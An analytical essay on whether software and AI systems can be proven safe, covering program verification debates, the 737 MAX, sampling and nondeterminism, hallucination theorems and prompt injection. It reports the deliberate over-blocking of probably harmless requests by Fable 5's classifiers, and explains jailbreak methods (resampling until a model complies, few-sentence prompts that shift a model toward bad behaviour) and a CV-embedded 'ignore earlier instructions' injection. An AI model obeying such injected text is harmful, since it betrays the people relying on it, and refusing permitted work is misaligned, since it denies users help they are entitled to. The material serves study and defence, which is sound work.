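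The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that a completely reliable guarantee of how a program will perform is "not even a theoretical possibility". An algorithm is an abstract object, like a triangle in geometry, and mathematicians can prove things about it. But a program running on a computer is a physical process, and people learn from experience how physical things behave. That experience can always turn out to be misleading.

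Computer scientists sent furious letters. Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), describes one of the calmer replies, by Bevier, Smith and Young. They granted that a real circuit doesn't always behave like its mathematical counterpart, but thought the gap was too small to matter. They added that if such a gap made proof useless, physics would be impossible too.

Barwise thought many of Fetzer's critics had confused a mathematical model with the thing it describes, but that Fetzer made too much of the difference. Applied mathematics always depends on a match between model and world that nobody can prove, and people still trust it to design bridges. Computers should be an easier case than most, since people built them and know how they work.

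Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a much shorter refutation. Every program, including one running on a real machine, meets a specification that is true whatever happens, and the proof takes one step. So proofs about running programs are possible, although this one has no practical value.

By 1990 Fetzer was making the more modest argument that a proof gives evidence about a program's performance but no absolute guarantee, and should be one method among several. Fetzer would accept a proof alone for a Nintendo game, but not for a radiation machine. That position seems right, and the seL4 list of assumptions is consistent with it. The PowerPC fault in CompCert is a small example of what Fetzer had in mind, since the proof was valid for a chip slightly different from the real one.

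### Correct code and the 737 MAX

A machine that matched its model perfectly could still be dangerous if a requirement were wrong, like the one that would let Khlaaf's automated car cut across traffic to reach its lane. Leveson argues in *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?* that bad requirements cause most software accidents.

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known recent case. Boeing gave the aircraft flight-control software called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down so that the plane would feel to pilots like earlier 737s. *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents* (Daniels, 2020) records that a MAX crashed twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Another crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 157. Fortune (2020) reported that in both crashes a single failed sensor triggered MCAS, which repeatedly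 pushed the nose down.

In an email discussion called *Correctness by Construction*, Daniels found no evidence that the MCAS software had violated its requirements. The engineers who wrote the requirements seem to have considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake once, but not repeatedly. If so, a mathematical proof that the code met its requirements would not have prevented either crash.

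The heading "MCAS Did Not Meet Its Own Design Requirements" in the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* appears to contradict Daniels. Both can be right, because engineers write requirements at more than one level. One of Boeing's design requirements was that MCAS must not interfere with a pilot's recovery from a dive, which it did. The code could still have done exactly what its own detailed requirements called for. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) treats these as separate checks, one comparing the specification with the system's purpose and another comparing the code with the specification. On Daniels's account, MCAS would have failed only the first check.

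People at Boeing had noticed the danger. In 2012 a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". According to CBS News, one engineer asked about repeated activation in 2016, and another employee questioned the use of a single sensor. FAA (2022) later listed both as safety issues with the aircraft. But this knowledge never got into the requirements, and a proof can only use what somebody has written down.

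Coding mistakes still matter. A reply in the same *Correctness by Construction* discussion named three flights, one on a Malaysian 777 and two on Qantas A330s, on which software that didn't meet its requirements could have destroyed the aircraft. It credited luck and good piloting with saving them. Leveson blamed the Therac-25 overdoses on poor programming. Airliner makers spend heavily on getting code to match its requirements, so it's not surprising if most of their remaining accidents have other causes, but a company with careless programmers should expect coding mistakes to cause a larger share of its accidents.

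### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its code looks. He proved that for any such property that some programs have and others lack, no single method can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether the program has it. When people object that mathematicians have shown program verification to be impossible, they usually mean this theorem.

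No checker can always tell whether a program for the radiation machine would ever order an overdose. Suppose one could. Take any program A that has no way of ordering radiation, and write a program B that runs A and, when A finishes, orders an overdose. B orders an overdose if and only if A finishes, so checking B would reveal whether A finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide this for every program.

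The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but it doesn't prevent anyone from proving something about one program. Similarly, no general method can decide for every equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers, but x + 2 = 5 is easy to solve. The seL4 team proved that every call to their kernel finishes. A checker can also avoid this limit by answering "don't know" when a program is too hard.

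Programmers have a further advantage because they choose which program to write. If they can't prove that a design is safe, they can simplify it until they can, though they will reject some safe programs this way. Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has, but a real computer has so many possible states that checking them one by one is usually hopeless.

### Proposals to prove AI systems safe

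In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed using proofs to control AI systems more capable than people. The idea relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A small program that people trust can check a proof from a source they don't trust. An AI could write software together with a proof that it meets a specification, and people would run the software only if the proof passed. Tegmark and Omohundro also hoped that researchers could extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

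In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out a framework that needs a mathematical model of the world the AI acts in, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. For a robot arm in a warehouse, the model would cover how the arm and the workers can move, and the specification might forbid the arm from hitting anyone above a certain speed. The proof could also establish an upper limit on the probability of such a collision, so the framework does not require zero risk.

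In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of small neural networks for an experimental system that keeps aircraft from colliding. Each network had 300 units, and the properties were simple statements about numbers, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft.

Most of the harm people worry about from AI is harder to put into numbers. An estate agent and a thief posing as one could both write "Please send the deposit today", and nothing in the text would distinguish the two emails. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argued that nobody can model the physical world well enough to get strong guarantees about the most serious threats from AI. Proving that a new molecule will hurt nobody, for example, would require something close to a complete model of the human body.

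Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for guaranteed-safe AI "speculative". Classical verification requires engineers to understand how a system works, but machine learning developers produce systems by training, without that understanding. Perception is also a problem. The warehouse robot would probably use another neural network to recognise people in its camera images. If that network mistakes a crouching worker for a box, the worker may be hurt even though the proof about the arm is valid.

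Dalrymple and colleagues reply to some of this. A model of the world can be deliberately pessimistic. If it allows a worker to move in any direction at up to ten metres a second, the proof holds for anything a real worker might do. A monitor can watch for events that the model excludes and switch the robot to a safe fallback. The specification also doesn't have to define harm in general. A rule that the arm stops whenever anything comes within two metres would prevent most injuries.

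These are good answers for the robot, although it would often have to stand still. They are much weaker for a general assistant that writes emails and gives medical advice. No fallback is obviously safe when a patient needs an answer, and a pessimistic model would have to treat almost any sentence as possibly harmful. Proof looks promising for AI systems with a narrow job and a physical limit that engineers can measure, but nobody has yet written a specification for general assistants that is worth proving.

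### Cheaper proofs

The labor required for verification used to be an equally serious objection. At the rate of the seL4 project, verifying a program of ten million lines would take more than 20,000 person-years. AI models can now do much of that work. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, including Tegmark, gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs of correctness. The models succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, and on 27 percent in Lean, which automates less. On the related task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the best score had risen from 68 to 96 percent in about a year.

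These were mostly small programs, but larger ones followed. Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, described one in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). The AI model Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used data compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing the compressed data always returns the original. The programmer Kiran Gopinathan then tested the new version on many random inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. Gopinathan did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs, and a way to crash the unverified part that reads archive files. Testing with Csmith had shown much the same pattern in CompCert fifteen years earlier.

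Cheap proofs largely remove the objection about cost, including the cost of redoing a proof after each change. The AI's mistakes along the way hardly matter, because the proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. No such checker exists for specifications. Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist who expects AI to make verification mainstream, predicted in December 2025 that the difficulty would move to writing the specification. An AI can help with that too, by drafting the specification or by asking about cases its writers forgot, as a Boeing engineer did in 2016. But somebody still has to act on the question, and proving that the original MCAS code met its specification would have left both aircraft just as dangerous.

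## What changes when the same input can give different outputs

Boeing's MCAS reacted to a faulty sensor reading the same way each time, and that consistency did not protect the passengers. Still, many people treat consistent behaviour as a form of safety. Shkinder (2026), in *Designing safe conversational AI*, a guide for product managers, calls buttons, forms and menus "boring, but safe" because they always do the same thing, whereas a chatbot might answer the same question differently five minutes later. Inconsistency causes problems, but people also blame it for problems that would remain if every answer were the same.

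### What counts as nondeterministic

Suppose a user sends an input x. The output may also depend on other things, such as a random number, the load on the server or the contents of a web page. If s stands for all of these other things, the output is f(x, s). A system is nondeterministic if, for at least one x, two values of s give different outputs, and deterministic otherwise.

Whether a system is deterministic therefore depends on what counts as its input. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, describes a server that can be called either deterministic or nondeterministic. Its core calculation always gives the same result when all its users send exactly the same requests, so its engineers can call it deterministic. But a single user cannot see or control other people's requests, and may get two different answers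 to the same question. The user's view matters more for safety because the user has to deal with the consequences of whichever answer arrives.

Nondeterminism is different from unpredictability, though the two are easy to confuse. A system is unpredictable if an observer cannot work out its output in advance. The chip designer Arm links the two, treating a system's reaction to equivalent inputs as a key measure of how predictable it is, but a system can have one property without the other. A roulette wheel is nondeterministic, but a casino can forecast its yearly takings quite well. Conversely, the programs that generate secret keys for encryption always produce the same numbers from the same starting value, or "seed", but nobody without the seed can guess the next number.

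Opacity is separate from nondeterminism. A system is opaque if nobody can explain its outputs. A three-line program that rolls a virtual die is nondeterministic but transparent. Removing every source of chance from a large neural network makes it deterministic, but its engineers still can't explain most of what it does.

A system can also be sensitive to small changes in its input. A deterministic customer-service program might handle "cancel my subscription" correctly and fail on "end my plan". In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that many still did worse when a task was reworded. People rarely type the same sentence twice, so this sensitivity will often look like nondeterminism to them.

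### Sampling

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the steps. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then uses a random number to pick a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. This random choice is called sampling. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is:

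pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T)]

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. Suppose there are only three possible words, with scores of 4, 2 and 0, and the word that scores 0 is harmful. At a temperature of 1, the three exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 63, so the harmful word has a 1 in 63 chance of being chosen.

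| Temperature | Word scoring 4 | Word scoring 2 | Harmful word scoring 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |

If 10,000 people sent this prompt at a temperature of 0.5, about three would get the harmful word. At 0.1, the chance of getting it is about four in a billion billion. The chance never reaches zero, because an exponential is always positive.

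Many developers also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. One common method, top-p, keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p set to 0.95 and a temperature of 1, the two harmless words add up to 98.4 percent, so top-p removes the harmful word and reduces its chance to exactly zero. But top-p selects tokens only by probability, so it always keeps the top-ranked word, even if that word is harmful.

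Developers can turn sampling off by setting the temperature to zero. Most software then chooses the top-ranked token every time, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero. This prevents unlikely failures, but it makes a failure certain when the harmful word is ranked first. On the prompt in the table, turning sampling off eliminates the harmful word. On a prompt where the scores are reversed and the harmful word scores 4, the model produces it every time with sampling off, compared with 86.7 percent of the time with sampling at a temperature of 1.

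*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much sampling affects whether models refuse harmful requests. Larsen sent 876 such requests to four small open models, 20 times each, using every combination of four temperatures and five seeds. Another AI model graded each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 percent of the requests received more than one grade. Across the five tries at a single temperature, the average share was 7.8 percent at temperature 0 and 19.4 percent at temperature 1. The models were much smaller than the ones most people use, so these percentages may not apply to larger models.

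Larsen warns that an attacker can keep asking. In cases where a model complied at least once in 20 tries, the median expected number of attempts before it complied was two. This is a weaker argument against sampling than it looks, because an expected two attempts means the model complied about half the time. In many of these cases, compliance may well have been the model's most likely response, so turning sampling off could let the attacker succeed on the first try.

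### Rounding on a busy server

Turning sampling off doesn't make most commercial models deterministic. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which a program adds them can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of adding 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰. If a program adds 0.1 and 10²⁰ first, rounding removes the 0.1, and adding −10²⁰ then gives 0. Adding 10²⁰ and −10²⁰ first gives a total of 0.1.

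Batching is the main reason a model's scores for the same input can vary. A server saves time by processing several users' requests together, and its software adds numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's requests can change the last digits of a user's scores. Engineers often blamed the chips instead, because chips run many calculations at once and might add up the results in whatever order they finish. But when Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, it got exactly the same result each time.

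A tiny change in the scores a model gives to possible next tokens usually makes no difference. But when two tokens have almost the same score, it can swap their order, and the model then continues from a different token. Thinking Machines Lab gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 answers gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so the nondeterminism did no harm here.

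The company then rewrote the operations that add up long lists of numbers so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size. With this fix, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the server ran more slowly. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 after some tuning.

Other developers have built on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation for SGLang, another program for running language models, and adopts the same kind of fix. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a later method, LLM-42, which enforces determinism only for the requests that need it, so the others need little extra computation. The paper calls exact reproducibility a "tractable engineering problem". That seems fair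 for a company that runs its own servers. Its customers have less control, because results can also vary with the type of chip and the number of digits kept in calculations. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes these factors as often beyond the user's control.

Rounding also matters when sampling is on. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that it slightly changes the probabilities, so a fixed seed doesn't guarantee a fixed answer. In Larsen's tests with sampling off, one model gave five identical answers to 73 percent of the requests, and another to only 18 percent. However, some grades at temperature zero changed because the grading model sometimes graded identical texts differently.

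### Changing context, tools and models

An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as searching the web or issuing a refund. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-service agent that receives the same complaint twice. The second time, it may find a newer refund policy or a different order status, or the database may not respond in time. The company may also have switched to a new version of the model. In the notation above, all of these changes are part of s. Fixing the random numbers with a seed does not prevent them.

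Some of this variation is desirable. A deterministic product can still be useless, as a banking app would be if it showed the same balance every day. But agents can turn small differences into large ones. A change of a few tokens may determine whether the customer-service agent looks up an order or passes the complaint to a person, and each later step depends on the earlier ones. Rabanser and colleagues gave agents each task five times, with the temperature at zero wherever the model allowed it, and found that agents which solved a task on one attempt often failed it on another.

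### Two systems with the same average risk

Rabanser and colleagues point out that an average failure rate doesn't show whether a system fails on particular tasks or at random. For example, system A might always fail on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest, while system B fails one time in 1,000 on every prompt. If all failures are equally severe and users are equally likely to send any prompt, both systems have the same average risk of one failure per 1,000 prompts.

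System A always gives the same result on a given prompt, so one test is enough for that prompt, but the tester learns almost nothing about the others. If A had to handle only 10,000 prompts, a tester could try each of them once, find all ten faults and be certain there were no more. One pass by System B doesn't show that it will always pass on that prompt, because B passes 999 times out of 1,000 anyway. More passes would strengthen the evidence that B rarely fails, but no number of them would prove that it never does.

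Suppose a user reports a harmful answer. With System A, an engineer sends the same prompt, sees the failure, changes the system and sends the prompt again to check the repair. With System B, the engineer would need about 1,000 attempts on average just to see the failure again, and one pass after the repair would be very little evidence that it worked. Hydari and Iqbal explain that engineers can often replay or approximate a failure if they logged the context, settings and tool results. But to repair B, they still have to lower its failure rate across all prompts.

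The two systems also do different amounts of harm once people stop drawing prompts evenly.

| Situation | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| A million people each send one random prompt | About 1,000 failures | About 1,000 failures |
| One person sends the same random prompt 1,000 times | 0.1% chance of any failure | 63% chance of at least one failure |
| An attacker knows a prompt on which A fails | Succeeds at once | Needs about 1,000 tries on average |
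| A user asks three times and takes the majority answer | Still fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 | Fails about 3 times in a million |

The second row matters most when a failure is fatal. Suppose each patient asks their own dosing question once a day for 1,000 days, and any wrong answer kills. System A would kill about one patient in 1,000, all on the first day, and nobody after that. System B would kill about 63 percent of them. If a wrong answer caused only a day of nausea, both systems would cause the same number of days of nausea, but System A's would all fall on one patient in 1,000, while System B's would average about one per patient.

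System A may therefore be unfair even when its average risk is low. If it fails on questions about a rare disease, the people with that disease face a risk of 100 percent, but this barely raises the average because they are few. System B spreads the same risk over everyone. On the other hand, somebody can warn System A's users about a known fault, and no such warning is possible for B.

Rabanser and colleagues prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. That is a good reason to choose System A once its faults are known. Until then, A's failures will surprise people as much as B's. Their consistency score is nearly the same for both systems. The score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate, which gives 1 for System A on every task and 0.996 for System B. The score is more useful for systems that fail often.

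Real models fall between A and B. Larsen examined one of the four models more closely and found that its responses were unstable for 89 percent of requests for copyrighted text but for none of the 15 requests about self-harm. A company that tested each request once could trust its self-harm results much more than its copyright results.

### Random programs that are never wrong

A system is absolutely safe only if f(x, s) is harmless for every x and every s that can occur. The outputs can still differ. For example, a program that wishes its users good morning in a randomly chosen language is nondeterministic, but the choice of language doesn't put anyone in danger.

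A program can make random choices and still always give a correct answer. Quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list, can pick an item at random, put the smaller items before it and the larger ones after it, and then do the same to each part. The list always ends up correctly sorted, and the random choices affect only how long that takes. For 1,000 different items, quicksort needs about 11,000 comparisons on average and 499,500 in the worst case. A slow run could still be dangerous in a device that needs an answer within a hundredth of a second.

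Other random programs can be wrong, but their designers can make the chance of error as small as they like. Encryption software needs large prime numbers, and it often uses the Miller–Rabin test to check them. The test picks a random number, called a base, and does a calculation that every prime passes. A number that isn't prime fails for at least three quarters of the possible bases, so its chance of passing k independent rounds is at most (1/4)ᵏ. For 50 rounds, that limit is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10³⁰. ISO/IEC's *Information security*, a standard for generating primes, sets 2⁻¹⁰⁰ as the maximum acceptable chance of error. At that level, a hardware fault is far more likely to cause a wrong answer than an unlucky choice of bases.

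Randomness even makes this test safer. A program that always used 2 as its base would accept 2,047 as prime every time, although 2,047 is 23 × 89. Like System A, it would have a permanent fault that an attacker could look up and exploit. With random bases, no composite number passes reliably. Repeating the test helps for the same reason that asking three times helps with System B. Repetition works only if each attempt has an independent chance of catching the error. Asking a language model the same question again won't help if it has learned a false answer and gives it every time.

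ISO/IEC (2020) also calls some methods of generating primes "deterministic" even though they use random bits. The standard uses the word to mean only that the output is correct with probability one. Most programmers would find this usage odd, but this property is the one that matters for safety.

A fixed rule can also make a random system safe in one respect. In the example with three words, a developer could block the harmful word before sampling. The other two would then have chances of 88.1 and 11.9 percent, and the harmful word would have a chance of exactly zero at any temperature. Similarly, the radiation program from Ralph Johnson's proof would never order more than L, even if its requests came from a random number generator. Arm lists both limits on outputs and reproducibility among the things that make an AI system predictable. Such rules work only when a program can recognise the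 bad output, and it could not recognise the fake estate agent's request for a deposit.

### What would remain if every answer were the same

If every AI company turned off sampling, adopted Thinking Machines Lab's fix and kept the model and its context unchanged, each prompt would have exactly one answer. Engineers could reproduce any failure a user reported, and they would need to test each prompt only once. Nondeterminism removes these advantages, but companies can partly make up for the loss by running each test several times and keeping good records.

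Testers would still have far too many prompts to test. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of just 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still too many meaningful ones to try. Testers also couldn't safely assume that a model that passed on one prompt would pass on a slightly different one, since models can be sensitive to wording.

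A huge range of inputs doesn't by itself rule out a guarantee, however. The error limit for the Miller–Rabin test covers all of the infinitely many whole numbers, because mathematicians have an exact definition of a prime and a proof about how the test behaves. General assistants still lack a specification worth proving, and making them deterministic would not provide one, so the missing specification is a more basic obstacle than nondeterminism.

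One of Shkinder's own examples, from the investment company Stockpile, supports this. Shkinder's team tested an AI agent that used outdated data to answer questions about current market conditions. The answers sounded reasonable and nothing crashed, so the team found the problem only by reading past conversations. A deterministic agent with the same outdated data would have misled every user in the same way. The team restricted the topics the agent could discuss, required a fixed format for its answers and wrote rules for how it should express uncertainty. These changes constrained the agent's answers without requiring it to give the same answer twice.

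## Whether a language model can be made perfectly safe

Restricting Stockpile's agent made misleading answers less likely, but nobody showed that it made them impossible. Since 2023, researchers have published several theorems about how much such measures can achieve in a language model. Each theorem depends on assumptions, and a company can sometimes build a product that doesn't meet them, so even the theorems that sound conclusive don't settle the question.

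### Bad behaviour that training only weakens

A language model learns from huge amounts of text, including scams, threats and abuse. Its developer then trains it to behave better, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly. Bad behaviour becomes rare but usually doesn't disappear. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) that, under certain conditions, if any bad behaviour remains, some prompt will bring it out.

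They treat the model as a mixture of two writers, one well behaved and one badly behaved. The probability that the model gives to a text is:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities that the bad writer and the good writer would give a text, and α is the bad writer's starting weight. Training makes α small, but a prompt shifts the weights. If the bad writer is more likely than the good writer to produce the prompt, the model continues it more as the bad writer would.

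Suppose α is one in a million, and each sentence of a prompt is 100 times likelier to come from the bad writer than from the good one. The odds on the bad writer start at one to a million, become even after three such sentences, and reach 10,000 to one after five. If training made α a thousand times smaller, an attacker would need only two more sentences to reach the same odds.

Wolf and colleagues give a number of sentences that is always enough:

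(1/β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

Here β measures how much the two writers differ per sentence, and ε is how close the model's average behaviour comes to the bad writer's, on a scale from −1 to +1. For models in the Llama family, the estimates are 18 to 30 for ln(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. With ε at 0.1, even the values least helpful to an attacker give only seven sentences.

They tested this on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with RLHF. Nobody can extract the "bad writer" from a real model, so they trained a copy to be disagreeable and used its sentences as prompts. About three sentences were enough to turn the original model disagreeable, and a fixed opening instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. They also estimated that β was five times as large in this model as in the version without RLHF. They conjecture that training may therefore make bad behaviour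 both rarer and easier to trigger.

The theorem applies only when α is above zero, so it doesn't cover behaviour that a developer has removed completely. Complete removal looks hard because softmax gives every token some probability, although a tiny chance of one bad sentence is not the same as a consistently bad writer. More importantly, the bad writer is limited to the model's knowledge, so no prompt can get a working recipe for a poison out of a model that never learned one and cannot work one out.

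The theorem also covers only the model, but most companies sell a model with other software around it. Wolf and colleagues show that generating n answers and keeping the best one adds only ln(n)/β sentences to the prompt an attacker needs. They do not consider a separate checker that can reject every answer. The theorem does not give a probability of harm in ordinary use either, because the prompts it describes may be ones that only an attacker would write.

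### Why models state falsehoods

Models also produce plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. A falsehood can lead to harm if a patient or a pilot believes it. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, traced some of these falsehoods to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

A good predictor is calibrated. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain, it rains on about 30 percent of those days. Kalai and Vempala asked what calibration requires of a model that writes about arbitrary facts, which no rule can settle, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday.

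The argument uses an old statistical method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 percent. Suppose a model is trained on a million true posts about people's lunches, and half of them report facts that appear nowhere else. About half of all future posts will then report lunches that are not in the training data, so a calibrated model gives about half its probability to such lunches. But the training data doesn't show which of those lunches happened, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so roughly half of the posts the model generates will be false.

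In simplified notation, with probability of at least 99 percent over the choice of training data:

H ≥ S − M − 300 × F/G − 7/√n

H is the hallucination rate, S the share of facts that appear exactly once, M the degree of miscalibration, F/G the ratio of true facts to possible falsehoods, and n the number of documents. For the million lunch posts, the last term is 0.007. If there are a billion false lunches for every true one, the F/G term is negligible, so a perfectly calibrated model hallucinates at least 49.3 percent of the time.

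This result assumes error-free training data, a model that writes without a prompt, and unseen facts that are all about equally likely to be true. The first two assumptions make the problem easier than it is in practice, so a real model could do worse. But Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. They found no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, since arithmetic follows rules, or to invent article titles, since real titles usually appear many times in the training data. Those mistakes must have other causes, which developers may be able to fix.

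A model can also avoid stating falsehoods by declining to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the theorem to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. Their counterexample is a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, and its lack of calibration doesn't harm its users.

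Real language models often guess when they don't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. They blame the way developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that gives that answer when unsure.

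"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, then giving one point for a right answer, zero for declining to answer, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model with probability p of being right can then expect p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9 points from answering, which is above zero only if p is above 0.9. This rule would discourage wild guesses, but a model that follows it may still be wrong nearly one time in ten on the questions it answers with the least confidence. As t approaches 1, the penalty grows without limit, and a model that is never completely certain would end up answering nothing.

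Kalai and Vempala's theorem also left open whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration alone. Das and Srivastava (2026) proved in *Innovation* that it cannot, at least in the same simplified setting. A model that innovates, meaning that it produces statements that were not in its training data, will hallucinate with high probability, and more training data alone will not prevent it. Their proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for statements about lunches but wrong for sums, because a calculator can produce a true statement that nobody has written before. So this theorem doesn't rule out the program with the list and the calculator either. That program would make a poor general assistant, however, because answering "I don't know" to a worried parent avoids a falsehood without giving any help.

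### Data and instructions

A model can produce falsehoods when nobody is attacking it. Prompt injection needs an attacker, but the attacker doesn't need access to the model. David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. A recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model does so, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction.

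Security engineers have seen this confusion before with SQL, a language for giving commands to databases. For years, attackers typed SQL commands into web form fields, such as the one for a surname. Carelessly written websites inserted the text into their own commands, and the database ran it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the surname separately so that the database never treats the surname as a command.

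David C argues that nobody can fix language models in the same way, because a model does not receive instructions separately from data. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the candidate's CV all reach it as one sequence of tokens, and it predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can train a model to give priority to some parts of the sequence, or mark the CV as data, but these measures only make a successful attack less likely. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated", and advises organisations to treat it as a residual risk. An organisation that cannot tolerate that risk in a particular system may have to build the system without a language model.

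OpenAI reached a similar view two weeks later about Atlas, its web browser with a built-in AI agent. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) calls the agent a higher-value target for attackers because it can read pages, click and type on a user's behalf. The company uses another AI system to search for attacks so that it can block them before criminals find them. But it also wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*. Experts called the risk "a feature not a bug" in Nolan's *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025).

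The comparison with scams is partly fair, since people still use email even though some fall for fraud every day. But a scammer has to persuade each victim separately, whereas an injection that works on one copy of a model will probably work on many others.

### Two theorems about prompt injection

Two papers from 2026 give mathematical support for these pessimistic views. *The Defense Trilemma* examines wrappers, which are programs that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. The paper proves that a wrapper can have any two of the following properties but not all three: it stops every attack, it leaves safe prompts unchanged, and it is continuous, meaning that very similar prompts are still very similar after rewriting.

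To see why, suppose prompts are arranged on a line from 0 to 10 in order of danger, and everything below 6 counts as safe. The wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged, including those at 5.9, 5.99 and 5.999. If it is continuous, it must also leave a prompt at the boundary, 6, unchanged, and it can make only small changes to prompts just beyond 6. If danger rises steeply enough there, some of those prompts will still be unsafe after the wrapper changes them.

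*The Defense Trilemma* has a weak point in its assumption of continuity. Text isn't continuous, and a filter can accept one prompt and reject another that differs by a single word. The paper excludes systems whose classifiers may reject or redirect prompts, and many AI companies use such systems. A company that rejects prompts still has to decide which ones to reject, and if it wants to be sure of catching every dangerous prompt, it will also reject some harmless ones.

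A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and uses the same system of numbers for instructions and data. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that prompt injection can't be perfectly prevented in models that do this and have no enforced separation between the two. This supports David C's argument about today's models, but it doesn't rule out a future design with enforced separation. It also doesn't limit what engineers can do outside the model. For example, they can give the model no way to send money, so that an injected instruction to send it would fail.

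### The Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026, Anthropic and the United States government disagreed over how far an AI company could secure a model. On June 9, Anthropic had released two versions of one model. It gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted organisations, for defensive cybersecurity work, because that version could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and nearly any human expert. It released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards.

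Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the most important of these safeguards as classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic deliberately set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

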